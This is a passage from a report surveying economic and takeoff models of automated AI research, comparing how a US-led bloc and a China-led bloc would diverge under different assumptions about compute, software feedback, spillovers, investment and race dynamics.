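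He measures capability by the length of tasks that AI can complete, as estimated by the evaluation organisation METR. This gives a return of 3.45 for capability, compared with 1.07 for efficiency. Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations, and efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. He does not treat the 49% as a probability because the inputs are so uncertain.

How much a bloc's chips matter also depends on whether efficiency or capability limits progress. If efficiency is the limit, research output in Tadepalli's equations depends on the number of AI researchers, and compute has the effect described above. If capability is the limit, output depends on the number of human researchers and the share of tasks left to them. Extra chips then add almost nothing, and a country with many human researchers but few chips is at less of a disadvantage. Based on his simulations,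 efficiency is more likely to be the limit.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) extends the feedback to hardware and works out the conditions under which automated research labour and economic output both grow explosively. According to Chan and colleagues, the paper finds that fast enough automation of software and hardware research could in principle make up for the tasks that remain hard to automate. When compute is split between blocs, a bloc gets the full benefit of the hardware feedback only if it can manufacture the chips that its AI systems design.

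### How far experiments limit progress

AI researchers need compute to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. If so, runaway growth is possible with fixed compute; otherwise, the supply of chips limits what a growing AI workforce can do.

Whitfill and Wu studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of compute and research labour between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. They used these changes to estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two. A value above 1 means that labour can largely replace compute, and a value near zero means it cannot.

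Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two versions of the model. When they counted research compute directly, the elasticity was 2.58. When they counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of the largest training run, it was −0.10, which is effectively zero. They had only 27 yearly observations and assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. Any change in that ratio over time could distort the results, especially for the second version.

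The two versions also have different implications for the blocs:

- **If the amount of compute matters,** a bloc with twice the chips can run twice the experiments and twice the researchers. Its research effort doubles whether or not one can replace the other, so α is still equal to λ. A shortage of experiments lowers ε and can prevent runaway growth, but the larger bloc keeps its advantage in speed.
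- **If the number of near-frontier experiments matters,** the larger bloc may have no advantage. It trains larger models, so each experiment costs more. Two blocs that divide their compute in the same way can run the same number, and α falls towards zero when experiments are the only limit.

In the second case, a smaller compute stock still means a smaller training run but no longer slows software progress. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about methods for very large models, but researchers already extrapolate from small runs and may get better at it.

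The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) makes experiments central to takeoff, which it divides into three stages. AI first automates coding, which lets a company run experiments faster. AI then matches the best human researchers at research taste, the ability to choose good directions and learn from results. Finally, it improves itself until it far exceeds the best humans at almost all cognitive tasks.

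Faster coding helps less and less in this model because the company runs short of compute for experiments. Better research taste still helps because it gets more out of each experiment. The fastest takeoffs usually occur when taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. In other simulations, the takeoff stalls until the company obtains more chips. A leading bloc could recover from such a stall sooner because it starts with more compute.

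In December 2025, Eli Lifland, who co-authored the model, put the chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence within a year at 30%, and within three years at 60%. He raised these figures from the model's 26% and 43%, partly because the model leaves out automation of chip production and research that needs less compute.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. Its median date for more than 99% automation of AI research is late 2032, assuming that compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates. In most simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035, even without superhuman research taste. Growth in chips accounts for much of the progress in this model, so the case with growing compute is the better guide to how a split in compute would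 matter.

### AI's contribution to research so far

AI systems already do much of the routine work at leading laboratories. Chan and colleagues, who include employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, report that, by Anthropic's figures, AI's share of the company's approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. By the same figures, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

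These figures measure how much work AI does, not how much it speeds up research. A laboratory may use AI to write large amounts of code that it would not otherwise have thought worth writing. GPT-6 also failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced staff could complete in hours or days. Chan and colleagues conclude that the productivity gains are still below the level needed for runaway growth, but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

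The AI Futures Project became much more confident during 2026. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November, unanimously forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. The forecast is based mainly on an estimate of how much AI is already accelerating research at one company. Such acceleration would favour the bloc where the company operates, at least until the other bloc had similar systems or obtained the results.

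### The case against runaway growth

Ord argues that continuous equations make runaway growth look easier than it is. AI systems improve in steps, because someone has to design, train and test each new system before it can contribute. He calls the length of a step the generation time. Infinite improvement by a fixed date would require infinitely many steps, so the generation time would have to shrink towards zero quickly enough to keep the total time finite.

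He illustrates this with a thought experiment by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. If AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, they then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes half a year. If this continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. But if every generation takes at least some minimum time, speed cannot become infinite by any fixed date, however large each improvement is.

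Chan and colleagues report that training runs can take three months or more. Developers can partly avoid this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model or by training more efficiently, but there is no direct evidence of how much of the delay they can avoid. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, adds that a large gain in one generation does not necessarily shorten the time to the next, and that checking new systems may take more resources.

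A minimum generation time would not stop growth from accelerating or protect the follower. If ε is positive, the blocs share nothing and each generation is many times better than the last, the leader's software advantage keeps growing. With α = 0.5 and nine times the follower's compute, it grows by at least a factor of three every generation.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) cites Erdil and Barnett, who argue that automating AI research is unlikely by itself to speed up AI progress. This is plausible if experiments are the main limit. Data may be another limit in fields such as biology, where AI cannot check its own work quickly. Even if r is above 1 today, it must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical and computational limits.

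The evidence so far does not settle whether this feedback leads to runaway growth. Estimates of r are too close to 1 to tell, and the only estimates of how well labour can replace experiments contradict each other. A two-bloc model should therefore include cases with and without runaway growth instead of treating it as the default.

### When the lead widens by itself

The software gap (the ratio of the leader's efficiency to the follower's) can widen even when the lag does not. The table assumes that compute is fixed and α is above zero, and the lag includes only software.

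| What the blocs share | Software gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, r below 1 | Widens to a limit | Lengthens |
| Nothing, r of 1 or more | Widens without limit | Lengthens |
| A constant fraction of research | Settles at a constant | Shortens if r is above 1 |
| Everything, after a fixed delay | Widens while growth accelerates | Constant |

When r is below 1 and the blocs share nothing, the software gap approaches the compute ratio raised to the power r/(1 − r). If r = 0.5 and the leader has nine times the compute, its software ends up nine times as efficient as its rival's. If humans did all the research, it would be only three times as efficient. AI feedback can therefore increase a lead considerably without runaway growth.

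A fixed delay in the spread of ideas matters more as software progress speeds up. If every idea takes six months to reach the follower and software efficiency doubles once a year, the follower's software is about 30% less efficient than the leader's. If efficiency doubles every month, the same delay leaves the follower's software 1/64 as efficient.

A limit on software efficiency would make the software lead temporary. Suppose software can improve only 1,000-fold, the blocs share nothing, and r is 1.25. In the example with fixed compute, a leader with 90% of the world's chips reaches the limit after 1.6 years. The follower's software has improved only sixfold by then, leaving a gap of about 160-fold. The follower reaches the same limit 3.2 years later, and from then on the leader's only advantage is its larger compute stock.

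## Output, reinvestment and rivalry between two economies

Once AI can do paid work, a bloc can spend the income from its chips on more chips. *GATE* models this loop in a single world economy with one budget. The equations below, again derived from GATE's, give each bloc its own automated tasks, digital workers, output and savings.

### Automation and output in each bloc

In GATE, the share of tasks that AI can do rises with the logarithm of the largest training run. If both blocs' runs are inside the FLOP gap, subtracting one bloc's automated share from the other's gives

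difference in automation = log₁₀(compute ratio) / FLOP gap

as a fraction of the labour tasks that remained at the start. With equal software, a 9-to-1 compute ratio and a gap of 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs), this is 0.954 / 4, or 24 percentage points. When the leader has automated half of those tasks, the follower has automated 26%. GATE's default gap of 5.9 OOMs reduces the difference to 16 points.

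The difference between the shares of tasks the two blocs have automated stays the same as long as their compute ratio does. If compute grows 2.6-fold and software 2-fold per year, each bloc automates another 18% of the tasks every year, so a difference of 24 percentage points puts the follower 16 months behind the leader. If distillation makes the follower's training run three times as effective, the difference halves to 12 points.

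A copied model still needs chips to run on. With a ninth of the inference compute, the follower can run a ninth as many digital workers on easy tasks. It can run even fewer on harder tasks, because its smaller model has to run longer. If 100 times as much inference makes up for a training run ten times smaller, the follower needs 81 times as much inference per worker on a task that the leader's model can only just do. It can then run only 1/729 as many workers on that task.

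How much output the follower loses depends on how far automation has gone. If AI supplies plenty of labour for every automated task, people move to the remaining tasks, which then limit production. Solving GATE's production function for this case gives

output per worker ∝ (1 − automated share)^(−1/(1 − e))

once other capital has caught up. Here e is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. It is 0 if the economy needs every task in fixed proportions, and GATE requires it to be below 1. The table assumes that the two economies are otherwise equally productive.

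| Leader has automated | Follower has automated | Output per worker, leader ÷ follower (e = 0) | The same (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 26% | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 75% | 51% | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| 90% | 66% | 3.4 | 11.5 |

The same 24 points therefore matter much more near the end of automation, when the leader has few bottlenecks left. The last row is an upper limit, because the leader would run short of chips for its digital workers before reaching that point.

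### World growth depends on both blocs

World output is the sum of the blocs' outputs, so its growth is a weighted average:

world growth = A's share of output × A's growth + B's share × B's growth

The two countries' shares of world output differ from their shares of compute. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay by Davidson, gives the US share of world output as about 25%. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (Qian and Liu, 2025) uses 2019 figures in which China's output is 68% of America's, or about 17% of the world's. China therefore has a much larger weight in world growth than in world compute.

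Suppose frontier AI raises growth to 20% a year wherever companies use it widely, and other economies grow at 3%. If only the United States uses it widely, world output grows 7.3% a year. If every country except China does, it grows 17%. The frontier models could be identical in both cases, so world growth is a poor measure of how fast frontier AI is advancing.

Some of the production made possible by the leading bloc's AI may take place outside that bloc. Davidson expects most manufacturing after AGI arrives to happen outside the United States, even if American companies lead, because most of the world's factories and workers are elsewhere. In his example, workers in Germany follow instructions from American AI systems to build better machines with German equipment. If American AI companies compete fiercely, the German firms could keep most of the gains.

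### When each bloc invests its own output

GATE's planner can draw on the whole world's output. In a model with two blocs, each bloc has to pay for its chips and research from its own output and whatever it can borrow.

If both economies spent the same fraction of output on chips, China's share of new chips would depend on its output share and the price it pays. At equal prices, it would buy 17%. If compute costs it 60% more, as the AI Futures Project estimated in 2025, it would buy 11%. If it had to rely on Huawei chips that deliver 3.4 times less computing power per dollar, it would buy 6%.

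In practice, the fractions of output invested in AI differ far more than the prices do. Private AI investment in the United States was 23 times China's in 2025, although American output was only about 1.5 times as large. China could spend much more, but export controls limit what the extra money could buy.

A bloc's income also limits how long investment at the frontier can keep outgrowing the economy. Suppose that AI investment doubles every year from $1 trillion in 2027 and cannot exceed 20% of output, the fraction that GATE's planner chooses at the start. With world output at $100 trillion, and ignoring economic growth in the meantime:

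| Whose output pays | Limit | Years until investment reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $5 trillion | 2.3 |
| Everyone outside China | $16.6 trillion | 4.1 |
| Whole world | $20 trillion | 4.3 |

After that, investment can grow only as fast as the output that pays for it. Excluding China's savings brings the limit forward by about three months, while relying on American savings alone brings it forward by two years. Access to the allies' savings therefore matters much more for financing the frontier than access to China's.

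If capital can move between the blocs, it goes where it earns the most. *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (Alonso, Berg and colleagues, 2020) models an advanced and a developing country that produce with labour, capital and "robots", a term that covers new technology broadly. Wages are higher in the advanced country because it is more productive, so its firms use more robots and gain more when robots improve. Capital then flows to the advanced country, and the developing country's output falls for a time.

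In a two-bloc takeoff model, such flows would speed up the frontier while slowing the follower's economy. But China is only loosely comparable to the country with few robots, since it installs about half of the world's new industrial robots, according to Qian and Liu. Political restrictions also limit how much Chinese saving could fund American data centres.

### Growth that depends on an economy's size

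Splitting the world economy has a larger effect if growth speeds up as output rises. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

where Y is output and k is a constant. The growth rate is k × Y, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Davidson's reason for expecting something like this is that, after AGI, output can pay for more AI labour, which produces more output.

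If the blocs do not trade or share technology, a smaller economy also grows more slowly. A bloc with 83% of world output grows at 83% of the rate of a pooled world economy, and the United States alone, with 25%, would grow at a quarter of that rate.

The leader's advantage then widens. If one economy starts 1.5 times as large as the other, then by the time its output has grown tenfold, the smaller economy's output has grown only 2.5-fold, and the leader is six times as large.

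Davidson points out that when countries trade, the relevant unit is the trading bloc rather than the country. If the rest of the world traded together, the United States could not outgrow it with 25% of world output. It would need more than half, which it and its allies already have together. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold in the industrial revolution, and Davidson calculates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%.

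Davidson finds the spread of technology a more convincing objection. Followers can copy the leader's discoveries, and American companies would want to sell their best products abroad. He tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only through a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely way to do this is for the United States and its allies to extend chip export controls.

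### Two planners

GATE's planner invests in research because the research benefits everyone. A planner for one bloc would count only the benefit to that bloc, and if it saw the other bloc as a rival, it would count that bloc's progress as a loss.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) represents this rivalry by giving each economy a payoff of

own capability − ψ × rival's capability

where ψ measures how much it minds the rival's progress. The paper treats the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides neglect safety to go faster.

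The formula alone does not make a bloc invest more, however. The rival's capability lowers the bloc's payoff, but the gain from one more unit of its own capability is the same whatever ψ is. The answer changes only if research crosses the border. With a spillover rate of σ, one unit of research is worth

- 1 + σ to a world planner, who counts both blocs' gains;
- 1 to a bloc that is indifferent to the other;
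- 1 − ψ × σ to a bloc that sees the other as a rival.

If half of all research spills over to the rival (σ = 0.5) and the bloc dislikes the rival's gains as much as it values its own (ψ = 1), research is worth a third as much to the bloc as to the world planner. The bloc would then spend less on research it cannot keep secret, more on secrecy, and relatively more on chips, which the rival cannot copy.

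GATE has an optional setting in which the planner is unsure whether AI can automate every task and finds out as the largest training run grows. This uncertainty usually makes the planner invest more cautiously. In a two-bloc version, the follower could learn the answer from the leader's larger run before paying for a similar one, so uncertainty would hold back the leader's investment more than the follower's.

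### Why a race may raise investment

Rivalry raises investment when the first to arrive wins a prize. Economists have studied such contests since the patent-race models of the late 1970s, in which firms compete to make the same discovery. The outcome depends on when a rival crosses a threshold, so each firm spends money to cross it sooner.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies the idea to three AI laboratories. Each decides what share of its compute to use for capability research. Arriving earlier improves a laboratory's chance of a commercial prize but also adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy all three laboratories' stakes. Takeoff lasts 18 months when the laboratories race, and would last 69 months under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff.

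Gan took the 18-month figure from an AI Futures Project scenario rather than deriving it, and chose the strength of the contest to make laboratories race at that speed. Gan's contribution is to calculate what drives the laboratories to race. At racing speed, one more month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard by 8.3 percentage points. Impatience and neglect of the risk to others would lead a laboratory to forgo a reduction of at most 0.75 points a month, so the contest has to account for the rest.

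The common rule also comes close to halting capability research. By Gan's formula, a 69-month takeoff implies that laboratories use only about 0.06% of their compute for this research, compared with 50% in the race. Moderate changes in the research share have much less effect, because the compute stock keeps growing and returns diminish. Halving the share delays the end of takeoff by four months, and using all compute for research would bring it forward by about as much.

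The most relevant result for two blocs is that sharing research can slow the frontier. In Gan's model, if every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. A high spillover rate can have this effect by removing the prize for getting ahead, even though it gives every developer more ideas. A race between blocs would probably be strongest where little research crosses the border and the prize for arriving first is large.

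### Why a race may waste investment

The extra money brings a less than proportional gain in speed, because GATE's returns to research spending are low. If two equal blocs share nothing, much of their spending pays for the same discoveries twice. When each spends 50% more, the world spends 50% more on research, but each bloc has only 75% of the research input that a pooled world had before the increase.

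Chip supply responds better to spending, but chips become more expensive. At 2.6-fold growth, GATE's cost curve implies that a bloc that doubles its spending gets 26% more new chips, each costing 58% more. Its stock then grows 3.6-fold per year. A bloc that expected a decisive advantage might consider such a large increase in frontier speed worth the price. If both blocs doubled their spending, neither would gain on the other.

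Rivals may also decide to hold back. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance their capabilities. They think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. As in the two-bloc rule, the frontier is the higher of the two firms' capabilities. Safety advances at a fixed rate, and once the frontier passes the safety level, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible.

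When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side wants to change). At intermediate risk, racing and restraint are both possible, and at high risk only restraint survives. Racing together pays less than restraint if the yearly risk exceeds

(1 − speed of safety) × growth in profit from joint progress

with the speed of safety measured as a fraction of the maximum development speed. For example, if racing together raises both firms' profits by 10% a year and safety moves at half the maximum speed, the threshold is a 5% yearly risk.

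Under restraint, the follower still races until it has caught up, while the leader may stop and wait. While the leader waits, the frontier stands still. Once the two are level with each other and with safety, the frontier advances as fast as safety does, however much compute either side has. Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

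Fudenberg and Koh give both firms the same maximum speed and make development free. A follower that had only a ninth of the chips, however, might never catch up, and the leader might wait a long time. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) includes a capability gap in its simpler game, in which two states either race or pause. It also includes the winner's advantage, uncertainty about the technology and the harm from losing control of superintelligence. If that harm is great enough, each state can prefer to pause out of self-interest.

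The two race models show that rivalry can either raise or lower investment, so a two-bloc takeoff model should not assume that rivalry always raises it. Neither race model gives a growth rate for chips.

### RAND's model of two economies

The closest published model to a two-bloc takeoff model is in *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND. Sytsma asks when a temporary lead in AGI becomes one that the follower can no longer close. He calls such a lead a decisive economic advantage and defines it by whether the gap widens by itself, however small it is at the start.

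The model tracks four gaps between a leader and a follower. Technology is the quality of AI systems, deployment is how widely the economy uses them, hardware is the capacity to run them, and capital covers other machines and buildings. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the blocs, so a gap of 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. After the head start has faded, three equations govern the first three gaps:

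change in technology = λx × technology + β × deployment in use

change in deployment = ρ × technology + λz × deployment − bottleneck

change in hardware = μ × income + λh × hardware

These letters are Sytsma's and are unrelated to the similar ones in GATE. Each λ determines whether a lead shrinks or reinforces itself. If λx is negative, the follower catches up by copying, and if it is positive, better AI helps the leader pull further ahead. β represents learning from use, ρ the effect of better AI on deployment, and μ the reinvestment of income in hardware.

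If the deployment gap exceeds the hardware gap, hardware becomes the limit. Deployment in use then equals the hardware gap, and the bottleneck term slows further deployment in proportion to the excess, with a strength of τ. Income depends on the other gaps:

income = 0.3 × capital + 0.7 × (technology + deployment in use)

Capital either adjusts immediately to differences in productivity or accumulates slowly through saving. Combining this with the hardware limit gives four cases, each with its own conditions for the gaps to close:

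| | Hardware does not bind | Hardware binds |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast capital** | λx + λz < 0 and λx × λz > β × ρ | τ > λz, λx + λh + μ < 0 and λx × (λh + μ) > β × μ |
| **Slow capital** | Same conditions, but any divergence takes longer | τ > λz, and technology, hardware and capital must together dampen the gaps |

The first case shows how a lead can grow without self-improving AI. If leads in technology and deployment would each fade at 20% a year on their own, the gaps widen when the product of β and ρ exceeds 0.04, as it does when both are above 0.2. Wider use then improves the leader's AI, and better AI encourages wider use, faster than the follower can copy. Sytsma calls this the development flywheel.

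The flywheel usually stops when deployment outgrows the supply of chips. But a second loop can replace it, where the leader spends its higher income on hardware, uses the hardware to deploy more AI and learns from the results. With middle values for how fast technology and hardware leads fade (λx = −0.15 and λh = −0.235) and for reinvestment (μ = 0.05), this loop widens the gap if β is above about 0.56. A chip shortage can therefore protect the leader's position, even though it slows deployment.

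### How often the gap widens

Nobody knows these parameters, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader gets a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, with fast or slow capital, and each run covers 20 years. He used data on smartphone adoption and on construction times for chip factories and data centres to set the rates at which leads in deployment and hardware fade. He had no evidence for β and ρ, so he used the whole range from 0 to 1.

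The table separates out the runs in which the leader becomes at least 100 times as rich as the follower. To reach that ratio, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower.

| Head start | Capital | Gap closes | Gap widens, below 100-fold | Gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 3 months | Slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 24 months | Fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |
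| 24 months | Slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |
| All runs | | 21% | 28% | 51% |

A longer head start makes the eventual gap larger but hardly affects whether it closes. Slow capital mostly delays extreme outcomes. In the runs that diverge without reaching a 100-fold gap, the leader is on average only 30% richer after 20 years, so many of the "decisive" advantages are small on any timescale a government plans for.

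The headline shares also depend heavily on the range chosen for λx. Sytsma draws it from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62% of runs have a positive λx, which makes technology self-reinforcing. These runs diverge because a positive λx violates the conditions for convergence with or without a hardware limit. Of the 2,024 runs that reach 100-fold, 1,942 have a positive λx. Nearly 80% of runs with a positive λx reach that level, compared with about 5% of the rest. Someone who thinks self-improving AI is unlikely should therefore put the chance of extreme divergence far below 51%.

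Sytsma's upper limit for λx rests on a series of guesses. He starts with software that doubles every six months and assumes that automated research speeds this up fourfold. He also assumes that half of the extra progress affects the quality of technology, and that the leader keeps a quarter of that after copying. The result is 0.53, which he rounds down to 0.5.

A constant positive λx also implies that copying never gets easier as the gap grows. Sytsma acknowledges that if it did, the gap could become very large but finite instead of growing forever. The research equations with partial spillovers behave this way. With half of all research shared, the follower's software settles at about half the leader's level, so a 100-fold income gap would have to come mainly from hardware, deployment and capital.

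### Can the follower stop it?

Sytsma also tests two policies that the follower can adopt once the leader is five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" slows the leader's research and hardware expansion. "Ecosystem containment" uses measures such as technical standards and procurement rules in other countries to restrict where the leader's AI can spread. Each policy has a weak, medium and strong version. The table gives the share of 100-fold gaps that each policy prevents within the 20 years.

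| | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial, λx positive | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| Containment, λx positive | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Denial, λx negative | 30% | 68% | 93% |
| Containment, λx negative | 10% | 15% | 19% |

If advances in technology speed up further advances, even strong denial mostly just causes a delay, averaging about 1.3 years. Denial can stop the feedback loop when the gap depends on reinvestment, though this result comes from only about 80 runs.

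Sytsma concludes that early action matters more than forceful action. That fits the runs with self-reinforcing technology, where strong denial prevents about a quarter of 100-fold gaps if it begins early. But when λx is negative, force matters at least as much as timing. Strong denial then works about equally well across a range of early starting points, while moving from weak to strong denial triples the success rate.

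In these simulations the follower acts against the leader, so they do not evaluate American chip controls, which the leader imposes on the follower. To carry out full-stack denial, China would need similar control over American hardware, and Sytsma does not model how it would get that control.

### What a gap model leaves out

Sytsma's equations subtract the follower from the leader, which removes everything the two have in common. The technology gap stays constant if both blocs' technology improves 10% a year, or if both improve tenfold. The equations therefore cannot give the speed of the frontier or the date it crosses a threshold. They also contain no training runs, FLOP gap or compute stock in absolute terms.

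Gap equations like these can give the difference between the blocs' growth rates. If the leader's technology is twice as good as the follower's and λx is 0.1, self-reinforcement adds 0.1 × ln 2, or about 7 percentage points a year, to the leader's growth relative to the follower's. A modeller could take the leader's path from GATE or the Full Takeoff Model and use the gap equations to estimate how far behind the follower is.

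The two kinds of model would need reconciling first. Sytsma assumes that AGI can replace human labour perfectly, while in GATE the tasks left to humans hold back output until AI can do them all. Sytsma shows in an appendix that imperfect substitution weakens the effect of deployment on income while human labour still matters in production. His simulations are therefore more relevant to the years after takeoff than to takeoff itself.

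### Other two-country simulations

Qian and Liu simulate China and the United States directly, using five versions of an economic model. In the first, only people produce. Later versions add AI as an assistant, benefits from having many AI agents, and AI that produces independently. American output stays higher than China's in the versions with AI assistants. When AI produces independently, China's output rises more steeply, and they conclude that China could narrow the gap with the United States or even overtake it.

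The model's inputs do not support a forecast. Its number of AI agents is an estimate of how many people use generative AI at work. That number grows by a fixed amount each year, about 3% at the start in both countries, far slower than the world's AI compute is growing. The model has no compute stock or investment decision, and neither country affects the other.

The calibration also attributes too much output to AI. Qian and Liu estimate human productivity from 2010 data and attribute to AI all 2019 output that this estimate does not explain, although generative AI was barely in use that year. When they test China's catch-up, they hold American AI efficiency constant and raise China's towards it, so they assume convergence.

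*AI Sovereignty* (2026) covers the interaction that Qian and Liu leave out, but only in diagrams. Two rival nations invest in chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers, and each may try to obstruct the other. Because these inputs take different lengths of time to build, a nation can identify a shortage years before it can fix it. A numerical two-bloc model would need separate delays for power stations and chip factories, whereas GATE uses a single adjustment time for both.
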